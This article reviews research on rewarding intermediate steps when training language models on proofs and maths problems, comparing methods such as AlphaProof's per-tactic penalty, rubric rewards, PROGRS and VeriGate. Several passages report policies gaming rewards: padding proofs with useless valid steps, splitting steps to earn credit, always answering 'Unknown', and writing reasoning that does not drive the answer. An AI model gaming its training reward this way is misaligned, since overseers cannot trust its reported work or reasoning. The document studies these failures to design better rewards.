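The number of open goals is a poor measure of distance, partly because many necessary tactics leave it unchanged. One proof in the paper shows that if $y = -3x + 5$ for every $x$, then $y - 3 = -3x + 2$. It introduces $x$, substitutes the formula for $y$ and calls an algebra tactic. Only the last tactic closes the single open goal, so it scores 1 and the two tactics it depends on score 0.

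Splitting a goal is often the key idea in a proof, but it increases the number of open goals. To prove by induction that $n + 0 = n$, a proof must handle $n = 0$ and then the step from $n$ to $n + 1$. The induction tactic turns one goal into two and scores 0. Closing the first case scores 0.5, simplifying the second scores 0, and closing the second scores 1.

The paper gives the formula for one tactic and doesn't specify how to combine scores across a proof. Adding them up would reward unnecessary splitting because, as in the bicycle experiment, there is no penalty for moving away from the goal. A tactic that closes the only goal earns 1, but splitting that goal into four and closing the cases one at a time earns 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1, or about 2.08.

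A policy could also earn reward by proving irrelevant lemmas. In Lean, it can state partway through a proof that 1 + 1 = 2 and prove it in one tactic. Lean reports that tactic as going from one goal to none, so it would score 1 regardless of the lemma's relevance to the theorem. The goal count works better for the nine substitutions in the Olympiad attempt that Kim and Yun described. Those substitutions would score 0 because they add facts without closing any goals.

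This experiment also left little room for improvement. Ji and colleagues trained on theorems that the model could already prove in between one eighth and half of its attempts, and sampled 24 attempts at each. Most groups of attempts would therefore have contained both successes and failures, which the outcome reward alone could distinguish.

### Estimating how many steps are left

A more direct approach is to penalize every tactic. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how this was done in AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that proved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Each tactic earned a reward of −1, so the total reward from any point was minus the number of tactics still to come. A 3-billion-parameter network learned to predict this total, and the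 prediction guided a search through possible proofs.

A fixed penalty per step can make writing nothing the highest-scoring option, but giving up could not reduce the total penalty in AlphaProof. An attempt ended only when the proof was finished or time ran out, so a policy that stalled kept accumulating penalties until the timeout.

When a goal split into independent parts, Hubert and colleagues counted only the longest branch instead of adding the branches together. If one case takes three tactics and the other five, the total after the split is −5, not −8. This treats the depth of a proof as its difficulty, much as Opedal and colleagues' measure does, so two useless tactics in the shorter branch would not lower the total. AlphaProof's success came from the search and about 80 million training problems as well as the reward, so it is little evidence of what the penalty per tactic achieves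 on its own.

In *QEDCartographer*, Sanchez-Stern, Varghese and colleagues (2025) trained a similar estimator for Coq, another proof assistant. They avoided hand-made intermediate rewards because models often learn to trigger them repeatedly. Their program used the estimate only to choose which partial proof to extend. It proved 21.4% of about 12,000 test theorems, compared with 19.8% for the best earlier tool of its kind.

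One of their examples is the induction proof that $n + 0 = n$.

| Tactic | Estimated steps left | Actual steps left |
|---|---|---|
| Start the induction | 6.0 | 3 |
| Close the case $n = 0$ | 5.0 | 2 |
| Simplify the other case | 5.9 | 1 |
| Close the other case | 0.0 | 0 |

The estimates are well off, but the search still succeeded because the alternatives had worse estimates. These errors would matter more for a progress reward. If it rewarded each fall in the estimate, the simplification would lose 0.9 points even though it brought the proof to within one step of the end. An estimate can be good enough to rank partial proofs and still be wrong about which of two neighbouring ones is closer to the end.

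*LeanProgress* (2025) predicts how many steps remain in a Lean proof, and can display the number beside each suggested tactic to help a person choose. *IneqAgent* (2026), which proves inequalities in Lean, has a language model compare the proof before and after a step and score the progress from 0 (none) to 1 (a complete proof). The model's instructions forbid credit for longer text, cosmetic edits and unsupported claims, and require it to check any apparent progress against Lean's output. But they allow credit for "useful intermediate results", so the model must still judge what is useful. A step that makes the proof worse scores 0, the same as one that does nothing, so breaking a proof and then repairing it could count as progress.

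### Rewarding sound tactics along with the proof

Kim and Yun rewarded whole proofs and added a score for each tactic, without trying to measure distance to the goal. Their work therefore tests whether checking individual steps helps when the reward already depends on proving the goal. Each tactic scores 1 in a successful proof and −0.05 or −0.1 in a failed one, depending on whether it comes before the first error. During training, they subtracted the group's success rate from each score.

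If one of four attempts succeeds, the success rate is 0.25. Each tactic in the successful proof gets +0.75, each sound tactic in a failed proof gets −0.30, and each tactic from the error onwards gets −0.35. These values are added to GRPO's usual advantage for the whole proof.

The table shows the share of problems that two 7-billion-parameter provers solved within 64 attempts. ProofNet has problems from undergraduate textbooks.

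| Model | Reward | MiniF2F (%) | ProofNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean | None (before training) | 56.7 | 19.1 |
| STP-Lean | Outcome only | 57.9 | 19.0 |
| STP-Lean | Tactics only | 56.8 | 17.9 |
| STP-Lean | Both | 59.2 | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 + STP | None (before training) | 57.2 | 17.7 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 + STP | Outcome only | 57.4 | 17.6 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 + STP | Tactics only | 57.8 | 17.6 |
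| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 + STP | Both | 57.8 | 18.5 |

Using both the tactic and outcome rewards was never worse than using the outcome reward alone, but the largest gain was 1.3 points, with standard deviations of about half a point. The "tactics only" reward also depends on the outcome, because a tactic scores 1 only if the whole proof succeeds.

Checking tactics accounted for only part of the gain. Kim and Yun also tried a penalty of −0.1 for every tactic in a failed proof, whether or not the tactic was correct. This penalty carries no information about which tactics were correct and only adds weight to the first token of each. STP-Lean still solved 58.7% of MiniF2F, so by this measure more than half of the 1.3-point gain did not depend on knowing which tactics were correct. The ProofNet result suggests the opposite, since the share solved there fell from 19.0% to 18.1%.

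The rule about errors reflects how a language model writes, which is from left to right. Kim and Yun argue that anything after an error therefore builds on an invalid start. Lean, however, stores a proof as a tree and can still check one branch when a different one has failed. The rule can be harsh on a proof with two independent halves, as in the Olympiad attempt, where an error in the first half meant that every tactic in the second was counted as wrong. But removing the rule lowered STP-Lean's results to 58.2% on MiniF2F and 18.3% on ProofNet.

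This scheme can give credit to valid but useless tactics, because useful and useless tactics get the same score if the proof goes on to succeed. But it creates no direct incentive to add more useless ones, since a tactic's score doesn't add to the credit of earlier tactics.

The incentive is slightly different when all four attempts at a theorem fail, because the outcome advantage is then zero and only the tactic scores remain. Each of the nine substitutions in the Olympiad attempt gets −0.05, and the arithmetic tactic that failed gets −0.1. Training therefore discourages a real attempt to finish the proof more than it discourages a safe, pointless substitution. The tactic scores are also zero if Lean takes more than 15 seconds, so a proof that would fail anyway scores higher if it is too slow to check. Average proof length stayed stable, which suggests that neither effect was strong in these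 runs.

In their theoretical argument for their scores, Kim and Yun confuse correctness with progress. They model the chance of finishing a proof as the product of the chances of avoiding an error at each remaining step. Every valid tactic then raises the chance of success, because it leaves one fewer opportunity to fail. This holds only if each valid tactic uses up one of a fixed number of steps. The nine substitutions were valid but brought the proof no closer to its end.

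Kim and Yun also relate the scores to potential-based shaping by setting the potential to zero at the end of a proof and working backwards. The potential at the start then equals minus the sum of that proof's tactic scores, so two proofs of the same theorem give the starting state different potentials. The shaping theorem needs a single potential for each state, so its guarantee doesn't apply, and they don't claim that it does.

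### Process rewards that didn't help

The least encouraging evidence comes from *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (Liu, Dhole and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained three Qwen models, with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters, on two kinds of problem. In one, the model has to work out the price of a dish from sentences that compare dish prices. In the other, it has to decide whether a conclusion follows from a set of logical rules. Both kinds include irrelevant information. In about half the problems, the researchers removed or altered essential information, so the correct answer is "Unknown" or "No".

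A typical price problem has 15 dishes, the price of one of them, and 14 comparisons. In one example from the paper, the question is how much a bowl of ramen costs. Finding the answer, 10 dollars, requires using nine of the comparisons in the right order. The other five lead to prices that aren't needed to answer the question.

Ordinary GRPO collapsed on the price problems. All three models learned to answer "Unknown" every time, which is correct for only half of the problems. The researchers also tried many ways of rewarding intermediate steps, but none was effective for any model on either kind of problem. They divided the reasoning at sentences, line breaks or explicit tags, and gave the reasoning and the answer either separate rewards or a weighted mixture. The step rewards came from a language model's judgement, a program that matched intermediate values, or measures of the policy's uncertainty.

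The paper reports this in a short appendix without scores, so readers can't tell how badly each version did or whether better settings would have made one work. Other researchers have trained small models successfully with step rewards on logic problems, as SPRING did by rewarding novelty. But a program that matches intermediate values in the price problem rewards correctness, and if it accepts any correct price, it also rewards the five irrelevant ones. Liu and colleagues also found that a plausible reward for algebra was of little use for logic, so they did not achieve the general method they wanted.

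Training on easier problems first worked much better, and so did ANCHOR, which added a correct solution to every group of attempts so that GRPO always had a success to compare with the failures. The table shows overall accuracy on the price problems.

| Model | GRPO (%) | Easier problems first (%) | ANCHOR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 50.0 | 50.0 | 60.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.0 | 97.1 | 99.3 |
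| Qwen2.5-3B | 50.0 | 94.1 | 65.7 |

The solutions that ANCHOR added came from a search that visits the whole problem and leaves the path to the answer until last, so a model learned to work out the irrelevant prices too. A distance reward would have penalized most of that work. But a model can justify "Unknown" only by ruling out every route to the answer, and problems with that answer have no distance to measure because the goal can't be reached.

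## Checking truth and progress together

Goal-based rewards can give credit to unjustified steps. In one hard problem, a model had to find every pair of functions $f$ and $g$ on the positive integers that satisfies a complicated equation. It tried two pairs, found that neither worked, and then wrote $f(n) = n$ and $g(n) = 1$ without deriving them. It tested this pair only at $n = 1$. It then made a calculation error while arguing that no other pair works, but the pair it gave as its answer was correct.

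An outcome reward gives this solution full credit. A progress reward would give most of its credit to the line where the pair first appears, because the policy or a separate prover can then copy the answer from that line.

### Right answers from unsound reasoning

In October 2025, Mang, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, with a reward for the final answer alone (*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, 2025). Four annotators then looked for faults in solutions with correct answers and sorted the faults into six kinds.

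| Fault | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected condition | Divides by $x$ without checking that $x$ isn't 0 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralization | Tests $n$ = 1, 2 and 3, then claims a rule for every $n$ | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writes the right value after confused or invalid work | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assumes a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
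| Harmless error | Gets $x = -5$ instead of 5 when the question asks for $\lvert x\rvert$ | 15 |

A miracle step is a more serious fault than a neglected condition because it leaves out the argument altogether, while a neglected condition may take one extra line to repair.

To find out where the miracle steps came from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer immediately and collected its 64 most probable answers. These included the right answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. They included it for 83% of problems with miracle steps and 63% of problems with other faults. The researchers think the model had memorized many of these answers, though they acknowledge that the evidence is only correlational.

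Stronger models take shortcuts as well. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied frontier models in August 2026 and classified between 8.2% and 44.1% of their right answers as coming from guessing, numerical search or a similar shortcut. The rate rose with difficulty, from 2.2% of solutions on common problems to 28.3% on olympiad problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge. Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because their automatic detector found only 61% of the shortcuts that experts had marked. But their figures also imply that experts disagreed with about a third of the detector's flags, so the missed shortcuts and false flags largely cancel out.

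What counts as a shortcut is also debatable. In one problem, a model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested the odd numbers nearby, and found six primes with the right product. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because a search replaced the number theory that the problem was meant to test. However, every step is true, and the matching product proves the answer because a number has only one prime factorization. A correctness reward should therefore accept this solution. A developer who objects to it wants to reward a particular method as well as truth and progress.

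### Scoring the whole argument with a rubric

Mang and colleagues replaced the outcome reward with a score for the whole argument. For each training problem, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric listing what a sound solution must do, such as checking a condition or proving a general claim instead of testing a few cases. A 4-billion-parameter reward model then scored each solution from 0 to 10 against the rubric.

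The researchers tested the trained models on the 2024 AIME with up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. The share of problems with at least one solution that had a correct answer and sound reasoning rose from 26.7% with the outcome reward to 62.6% with the rubric reward. When only the answer had to be correct, the share rose from 57.9% to 83.9%. Across their four benchmarks, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50 and neglected conditions from 232 to 113. Harmless errors rose from 67 to 118, which they attribute to longer solutions with more room for small slips.

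The figure of 62.6% comes from a lenient test. A problem counts as solved if the judge accepts any of 1,024 attempts, so one unsound solution accepted by mistake is enough. The judge was Gemini, which had also written the rubrics and scored the reward model's training data. Human checks showed that Gemini didn't favour the rubric-trained policy, but Mang and colleagues couldn't separate the benefit of rubrics from the benefit of learning from a stronger model. Also, 17.6% of the solutions that the reward model gave full marks were unsound.

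Padding shouldn't raise a score for the whole argument, and longer responses were slightly less likely to be sound (a correlation of −0.24).

### Whether the written reasoning matters

The reasoning can also be irrelevant to how the model gets its answer. In April 2026, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues introduced two measures of this in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*.

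The first, causal importance, tests whether the model's answer depends on the reasoning. A program cuts the reasoning after $k$ tokens and makes the model answer from there. Let $p_k$ be the probability of the model's original answer at that point, and $p_T$ its probability after all $T$ tokens. The measure is

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the model has settled on its answer before it starts to reason, the measure is close to 0.

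The second measure, sufficiency, tests whether the reasoning makes sense on its own. A program deletes the final answer from the reasoning, and GPT-4o-mini predicts the answer from what remains, once with the question and once without it. The reasoning scores 1 if the two predictions agree and 0 otherwise.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with an outcome reward on 40 kinds of puzzle. Causal importance fell on 19 of them and sufficiency on 17. They then trained the same model to answer without reasoning. This version was about 5 points more accurate on average than the reasoning version on puzzles where both measures had ended up low, but 18 points less accurate on the rest. An outcome reward can therefore improve answers while the written reasoning contributes nothing.

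Two remedies worked. The first, tested on eight puzzles where both measures were near zero, was to have the model imitate 64 examples of reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini before the same reinforcement learning. Causal importance then ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and sufficiency at about 0.65 instead of less than 0.1. The second was to add one of the measures to the outcome reward, which usually raised both measures and left accuracy about the same.

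If causal importance is used as a reward, a model can raise its score by adding detours, a weakness Yu and colleagues don't discuss. In the height problem, suppose the model becomes sure of its answer only when it writes "A is taller than D". If it adds 21 detours before that line, nearly all the cuts fall where it is still unsure, which raises the average. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, longer reasoning was associated with higher scores on both measures, although that could also reflect fuller working. Neither measure tests whether the reasoning is valid.

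### Five attempts at the height problem

To reward both truth and progress, most researchers combine step scores with a check of the final answer. The height problem, which asks whether A is taller than D, shows how much the method of combining them matters. Suppose the policy makes five attempts:

- **The proof** derives that A is taller than C and then that A is taller than D, and answers yes.
- **The padded proof** does the same after 21 detours about the other eight people.
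- **The lucky attempt** writes "The problem states that A is taller than D", which is false, and answers yes.
- **The near miss** correctly derives that A is taller than C, then misreads a clue, writes "D is taller than A" and answers no.
- **The detours alone** make 21 true comparisons and never answer.

A right answer earns 5 points and a valid step scores 1. A perfect checker gives the two false steps 0.

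| Attempt | Valid steps | Sum of steps + answer | Steps count only if the answer is right | Averages, centred among wrong attempts | Credit up to the first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The proof | 2 of 2 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| The padded proof | 23 of 23 | 28 | 28 | 6 | 5 |
| The lucky attempt | 0 of 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| The near miss | 1 of 2 | 1 | 0 | −0.25 | 2.5, then 0 |
| The detours alone | 21 of 21 | 21 | 0 | +0.25 | 2.5 |

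None of the four methods ranks the near miss above the detours, although only the near miss contains a useful step. Ranking it higher would require a measure of relevance or progress, which a validity checker doesn't provide.

### Adding step rewards to the outcome

The most common method is to add the rewards together, as the factuality reward for long answers did. Padding an attempt with extra steps raises the score if the step rewards are summed, but not if they are averaged. With averaging, the five attempts score 6, 6, 5, 0.5 and 1. The lucky attempt keeps its 5 points for the answer, and the policy can still learn from failed attempts because their step scores differ.

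Even when step scores are averaged, adding them to the outcome reward has often done worse than using the outcome reward alone. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this combination on three Qwen3 policies with 4 or 8 billion parameters, and accuracy over eight benchmarks was 1.4 to 3.1 points lower than with GRPO. *VeriGate* reports a related test that added the outcome reward to every step's score, where increasing the weight of the outcome reward brought no consistent improvement.

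More informative step scores can make addition work. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) first checked 1,000 solutions from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They found that 18.2% of the steps were wrong in solutions with right answers, and 49.9% were correct in solutions with wrong answers. A single reward for the whole solution scores all of these steps incorrectly.

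GPT-5 solved each training problem several times, compared its right and wrong solutions, and used them to write a rubric for scoring steps separately. The rubric had three kinds of item: expected steps, known mistakes, and optional extras such as a second method. During training, a 20-billion-parameter judge model matched each item to a step. The training algorithm compared each step's rubric score with the scores of the same-numbered step in other attempts, then added the result to the usual advantage for the final answer.

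A rubric for the height problem might reward deriving that A is taller than C and penalize inventing a clue. The detours would earn nothing because they match neither item, the lucky attempt would lose points, and the near miss would get credit for its useful step. Padding could still earn points for optional extras, but each kind of item has a fixed total, which limits the gain.

The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. DAPO is a variant of GRPO with an outcome reward only.

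| Reward | Qwen3-8B (%) | Qwen3-32B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 53.4 | 54.6 |
| Outcome only, GRPO | 58.5 | 61.7 |
| Outcome only, DAPO | 67.3 | 72.3 |
| One rubric score per solution | 69.0 | 73.1 |
| Rubric scores per step | 72.5 | 75.8 |

Normalizing the rubric and outcome scores separately keeps rubric scores out of the comparison between answers. Xie and colleagues argue that this removes the incentive to game the rubric, but a step with a higher rubric score still gets a higher advantage. Merging the two scores before normalizing lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's average only to 72.1%. Comparing same-numbered steps mattered far more. Without that comparison, the average fell to 56.8% and the policy ended up writing its whole solution as one step.

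### Step rewards that are never positive

Another option is a step reward that can never be positive, such as the logarithm of a PRM's estimate. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, used one in September 2025 in a method called conditional reward modelling. Their reward model estimates $h(t)$, the chance that step $t$ is the first to go wrong, given that every earlier step was sound. The step's reward is

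$$r_t = \log(1 - h(t))$$

The sum of these rewards over a solution is the logarithm of the estimated chance that no step went wrong. Suppose the model sets $h$ to 0.01 for every valid step in the height problem and 0.9 for every false one. The proof then scores −0.02, the padded proof −0.23, the lucky attempt −2.30 and the near miss −2.31. Padding a solution with true statements now lowers its score slightly. Failed attempts are still useful for training, because the near miss loses almost all of its points at the false step.

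The detours alone score −0.21, better than the padded proof, unless the reward model also learns to penalize a solution that ends without an answer. It may learn this because its training data includes whether each final answer was right. But the training treats every solution with a right answer as free of errors. A false step that often leads to right answers will therefore get a small $h$, so the −2.30 for the lucky attempt is probably too low.

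The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards. These are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Step reward | Without outcome reward (%) | With outcome reward (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 43.7 |
| Ordinary PRM | 36.9 | – |
| PURE (lowest step score) | 42.2 | 46.7 |
| Conditional | 48.5 | 49.7 |

With the ordinary PRM, the policy filled its responses with repetition, and the reward rose as accuracy fell. With conditional rewards, neither problem occurred, even when no program checked the answers. The 1.2-point difference in the last row should be treated with caution, because adding the outcome reward raised accuracy on five benchmarks but lowered the number of 2024 AIME problems solved from 13 to 10 out of 30.

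### Paying for steps only when the answer is right

A stricter method gives step rewards only to attempts that end in a right answer. The detours alone then earn nothing, so the policy can't replace the proof with them. But if the rewards are summed, the padded proof still scores 28. The policy loses at most one step's reward for a false step that leads to a right answer, and that step may secure the 5 points for the answer. When every attempt fails, the policy learns nothing, as with a plain outcome reward. SPRING softened this rule by halving the step rewards for wrong answers.

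SCOPE-RL used the strict version in its second stage of training, which mainly made solutions shorter. This fits the design, because a reward that only distinguishes between correct answers can teach the policy to write better solutions to problems it already solves, but helps little on problems it always fails.

### Ranking attempts with the same outcome

Step scores can also serve mainly to rank attempts that the answer check can't separate. Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati introduced PROGRS in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (April 2026). PROGRS averages the step scores of each attempt. It then takes the mean score of the wrong attempts at a problem and subtracts it from each wrong attempt's score, so that wrong attempts get no bonus overall. Right attempts keep their full scores.

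In one example, the problem is to find the largest value of $(wx+xy+yz)/(w^2+x^2+y^2+z^2)$ for positive numbers. The policy assumed that all four numbers are equal and got 3/4, but the right answer is $(1+\sqrt{5})/4$, about 0.81. The argument was tidy and earned an average score of 0.736. The wrong attempts at that problem averaged 0.643, so after centring, this attempt's bonus was only 0.093.

The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

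| Training | MATH-500 (%) | OlympiadBench (%) | AMC 2023 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only, 8 attempts per problem | 68.4 | 31.3 | 48.8 |
| Outcome only, 16 attempts | 69.7 | 32.0 | 52.0 |
| PROGRS, 8 attempts | 74.9 | 35.1 | 59.0 |
| PROGRS without centring | 67.8 | 30.8 | 54.0 |

Centring clearly helped, but perhaps not for the reason the paper gives. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues argue that it only reduces noise and leaves the average update unchanged. Their argument relies on an identity that holds for all attempts together, but not for the wrong ones alone. Lowering the reward for every wrong attempt by 0.75, as in the height example, widens the gap between right and wrong answers as much as raising the reward for a right answer from 5 to 5.75. Some of the improvement may therefore come from giving the outcome more weight, and none of the alternatives they tested made that change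 alone.

Because PROGRS uses averages, padding can't raise the score of a proof that is already sound, but it can still make an error count for less. When an attempt reaches the right answer by luck despite a false step, that step lowers its average, but the attempt will usually still outscore every wrong one. The policy also learns from failed attempts, even when all of them fail, though in the height example it would learn to prefer the detours to the near miss.

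With a 7-billion-parameter policy, PROGRS scored 1.5 to 4.2 points higher than the best outcome-only run on three benchmarks but lower on the other three, with a gap of 9 points on AMC 2023.

VeriGate, from May 2026, uses step scores more sparingly. If a problem has both right and wrong attempts, it ignores them and uses ordinary GRPO, so padding or a lucky step can affect the reward only by changing the answer. It uses step scores only when every attempt is wrong, which happens often. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy failed all its attempts on 45.6% of the MATH training problems.

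| Reward, 1.5-billion-parameter policy | Average over six benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|
| Outcome only, GRPO | 24.8 |
| Outcome only, Dr. GRPO (a corrected version) | 26.6 |
| Product of step scores, no outcome reward | 10.0 |
| Product of step scores, only when all attempts fail | 26.7 |
| VeriGate's step credit on every problem | 21.7 |
| VeriGate | 27.8 |

Restricting the step scores to problems with no correct attempts turned a very harmful reward into a harmless or mildly useful one. But the gain over GRPO is only 3 points and comes mostly from one benchmark, AMC, where accuracy rose from 15.1% to 27.7%. The paper's headline figure of about 20% is an average of the relative gains. The gain over Dr. GRPO is about 1 point.

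When all attempts fail, VeriGate credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps, then normalizes across the group. This restores the incentive to pad. Suppose the only two attempts at the height problem are the near miss and the one made up entirely of detours. The first detour gets an advantage of +1.68 because 20 valid steps follow it. "A is taller than C" gets −1.40, almost as low as the −1.55 for the false step after it. Without the later scores, every valid step would get +0.21 and the false step −4.69, which is much closer to what a developer would want.

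Including later scores still worked better in the experiments, averaging 27.8% against 25.3% without them. The researchers suggest that later steps help correct a noisy PRM's judgement of earlier ones, a benefit that can't appear in an example with a perfect checker. They also prove that adding the same amount to every cumulative score changes nothing. But the proof doesn't cover padding, because when a PRM overrates every step by the same amount, the cumulative scores rise by different amounts depending on how many steps remain.

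### Crediting steps up to the first error

Liu and colleagues' January 2026 work, which also tested simple addition, used a PRM only to find the first wrong step. In a correct attempt, every token gets a reward of 1. In an incorrect attempt, tokens before the first error get 0.5 and the rest get 0. Training then subtracts the group average from these rewards.

They examined 3,000 wrong attempts and found that 88% began with at least one correct step. They also had a policy continue from these correct beginnings on the 2025 AIME. On 8 of the 30 problems, the policy had failed 32 times from scratch but succeeded at least once when continuing. This comparison favors the continuations, because each beginning got its own 32 new attempts.

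The first version encouraged the policy to split its steps. If one long step contains five sound lines and then a mistake, the PRM rejects all six lines, but if the policy writes each line as a separate step, the first five earn credit. Policies learned to do this, so the number of steps grew. Liu and colleagues then left the last part of the credited text unrewarded, cutting off as many tokens as the question contains. This reduced the number of steps substantially, but they don't claim it is the best rule.

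The table gives average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks.

| Policy | GRPO (%) | One score for the share of correct steps (%) | Credit up to the first error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7 | 32.4 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6 | 35.0 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking mode off | 42.9 | 43.1 | 44.8 |

The method in the middle column also uses the position of the first error, but turns it into a single score for the whole attempt. This method helped only one of the three policies, so much of the benefit seems to come from giving different credit to the text before and after the mistake.

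This method makes the best use of failed attempts when they contain useful work. The near miss gets credit for its first step and none for its second. But the detours alone contain no error, so all of their text earns credit, while an attempt at the proof loses credit as soon as it goes wrong. Adding more detours doesn't raise the reward per token, so the model has an incentive to avoid risk but not to write more. The method doesn't look for errors when the answer is right, so it doesn't penalize a lucky false step.

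### Whether step rewards are worth their cost

Developers who can check final answers have good reasons to leave step rewards out. The report on DeepSeek-R1 cited the risk of reward hacking. A developer with limited time might also gain more from improving the outcome training first. In 8-billion-parameter experiments by Xie and colleagues, switching from GRPO to DAPO, with no step rewards, raised the average score by 8.7 points to 67.3%. GRPO-VPS, which rewards steps for raising the policy's own probability of the right answer, scored 61.7%.

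Their method beat DAPO by 5.3 points with an 8-billion-parameter model and by 3.5 with a 32-billion-parameter model, but it used more resources. GPT-5 solved and annotated about 16,000 problems, and a 20-billion-parameter judge model evaluated the attempts during training. Their baselines don't include an outcome-only run that used the same resources for more attempts or for imitating GPT-5's solutions.

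Estimates of the extra computation differ. Liu and colleagues report that updates with their PRM took about 1.1 times as long as GRPO updates. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues warn that scoring steps can substantially increase the computation needed for training, and their comparison by number of attempts leaves out most of that increase. Both groups used PRMs with 7 billion parameters, but Liu and colleagues' policies had 4 or 8 billion parameters, while the smaller PROGRS policy had 1.5 billion. Scoring would therefore have been a much larger share of the computation used to train the smaller PROGRS policy.

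The case for checking both is strongest for problems that the policy never solves, because extra attempts may still not produce a right answer to reward. *VeriGate* includes a run trained only on about 3,000 MATH problems that the 1.5-billion-parameter policy had failed in every attempt after some ordinary training. The policy then averaged 24.7% across the six benchmarks with VeriGate and 14.9% with GRPO. Liu and colleagues' method also increased the number of problems that a policy could solve at all. With 128 attempts at each AIME problem, the 8-billion-parameter policy solved 59.9%, compared with 53.3% after GRPO. For the 4-billion-parameter base model, however, an outcome-only method designed for repeated attempts did slightly better than theirs, with 54.6% against 53.4%.

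The two sides also want different things from training. A developer who needs only answers could reasonably drop the reasoning on the puzzles where Yu and colleagues found that it made no difference. If people will read the reasoning and rely on it, answer accuracy doesn't fully measure what step rewards achieve. With Xie and colleagues' step-wise rubrics, 14 of 30 solutions on the 2025 AIME had a right answer and no wrong steps, compared with 10 of 29 when each solution got a single rubric score. The sample is small, and a language model judged the steps.
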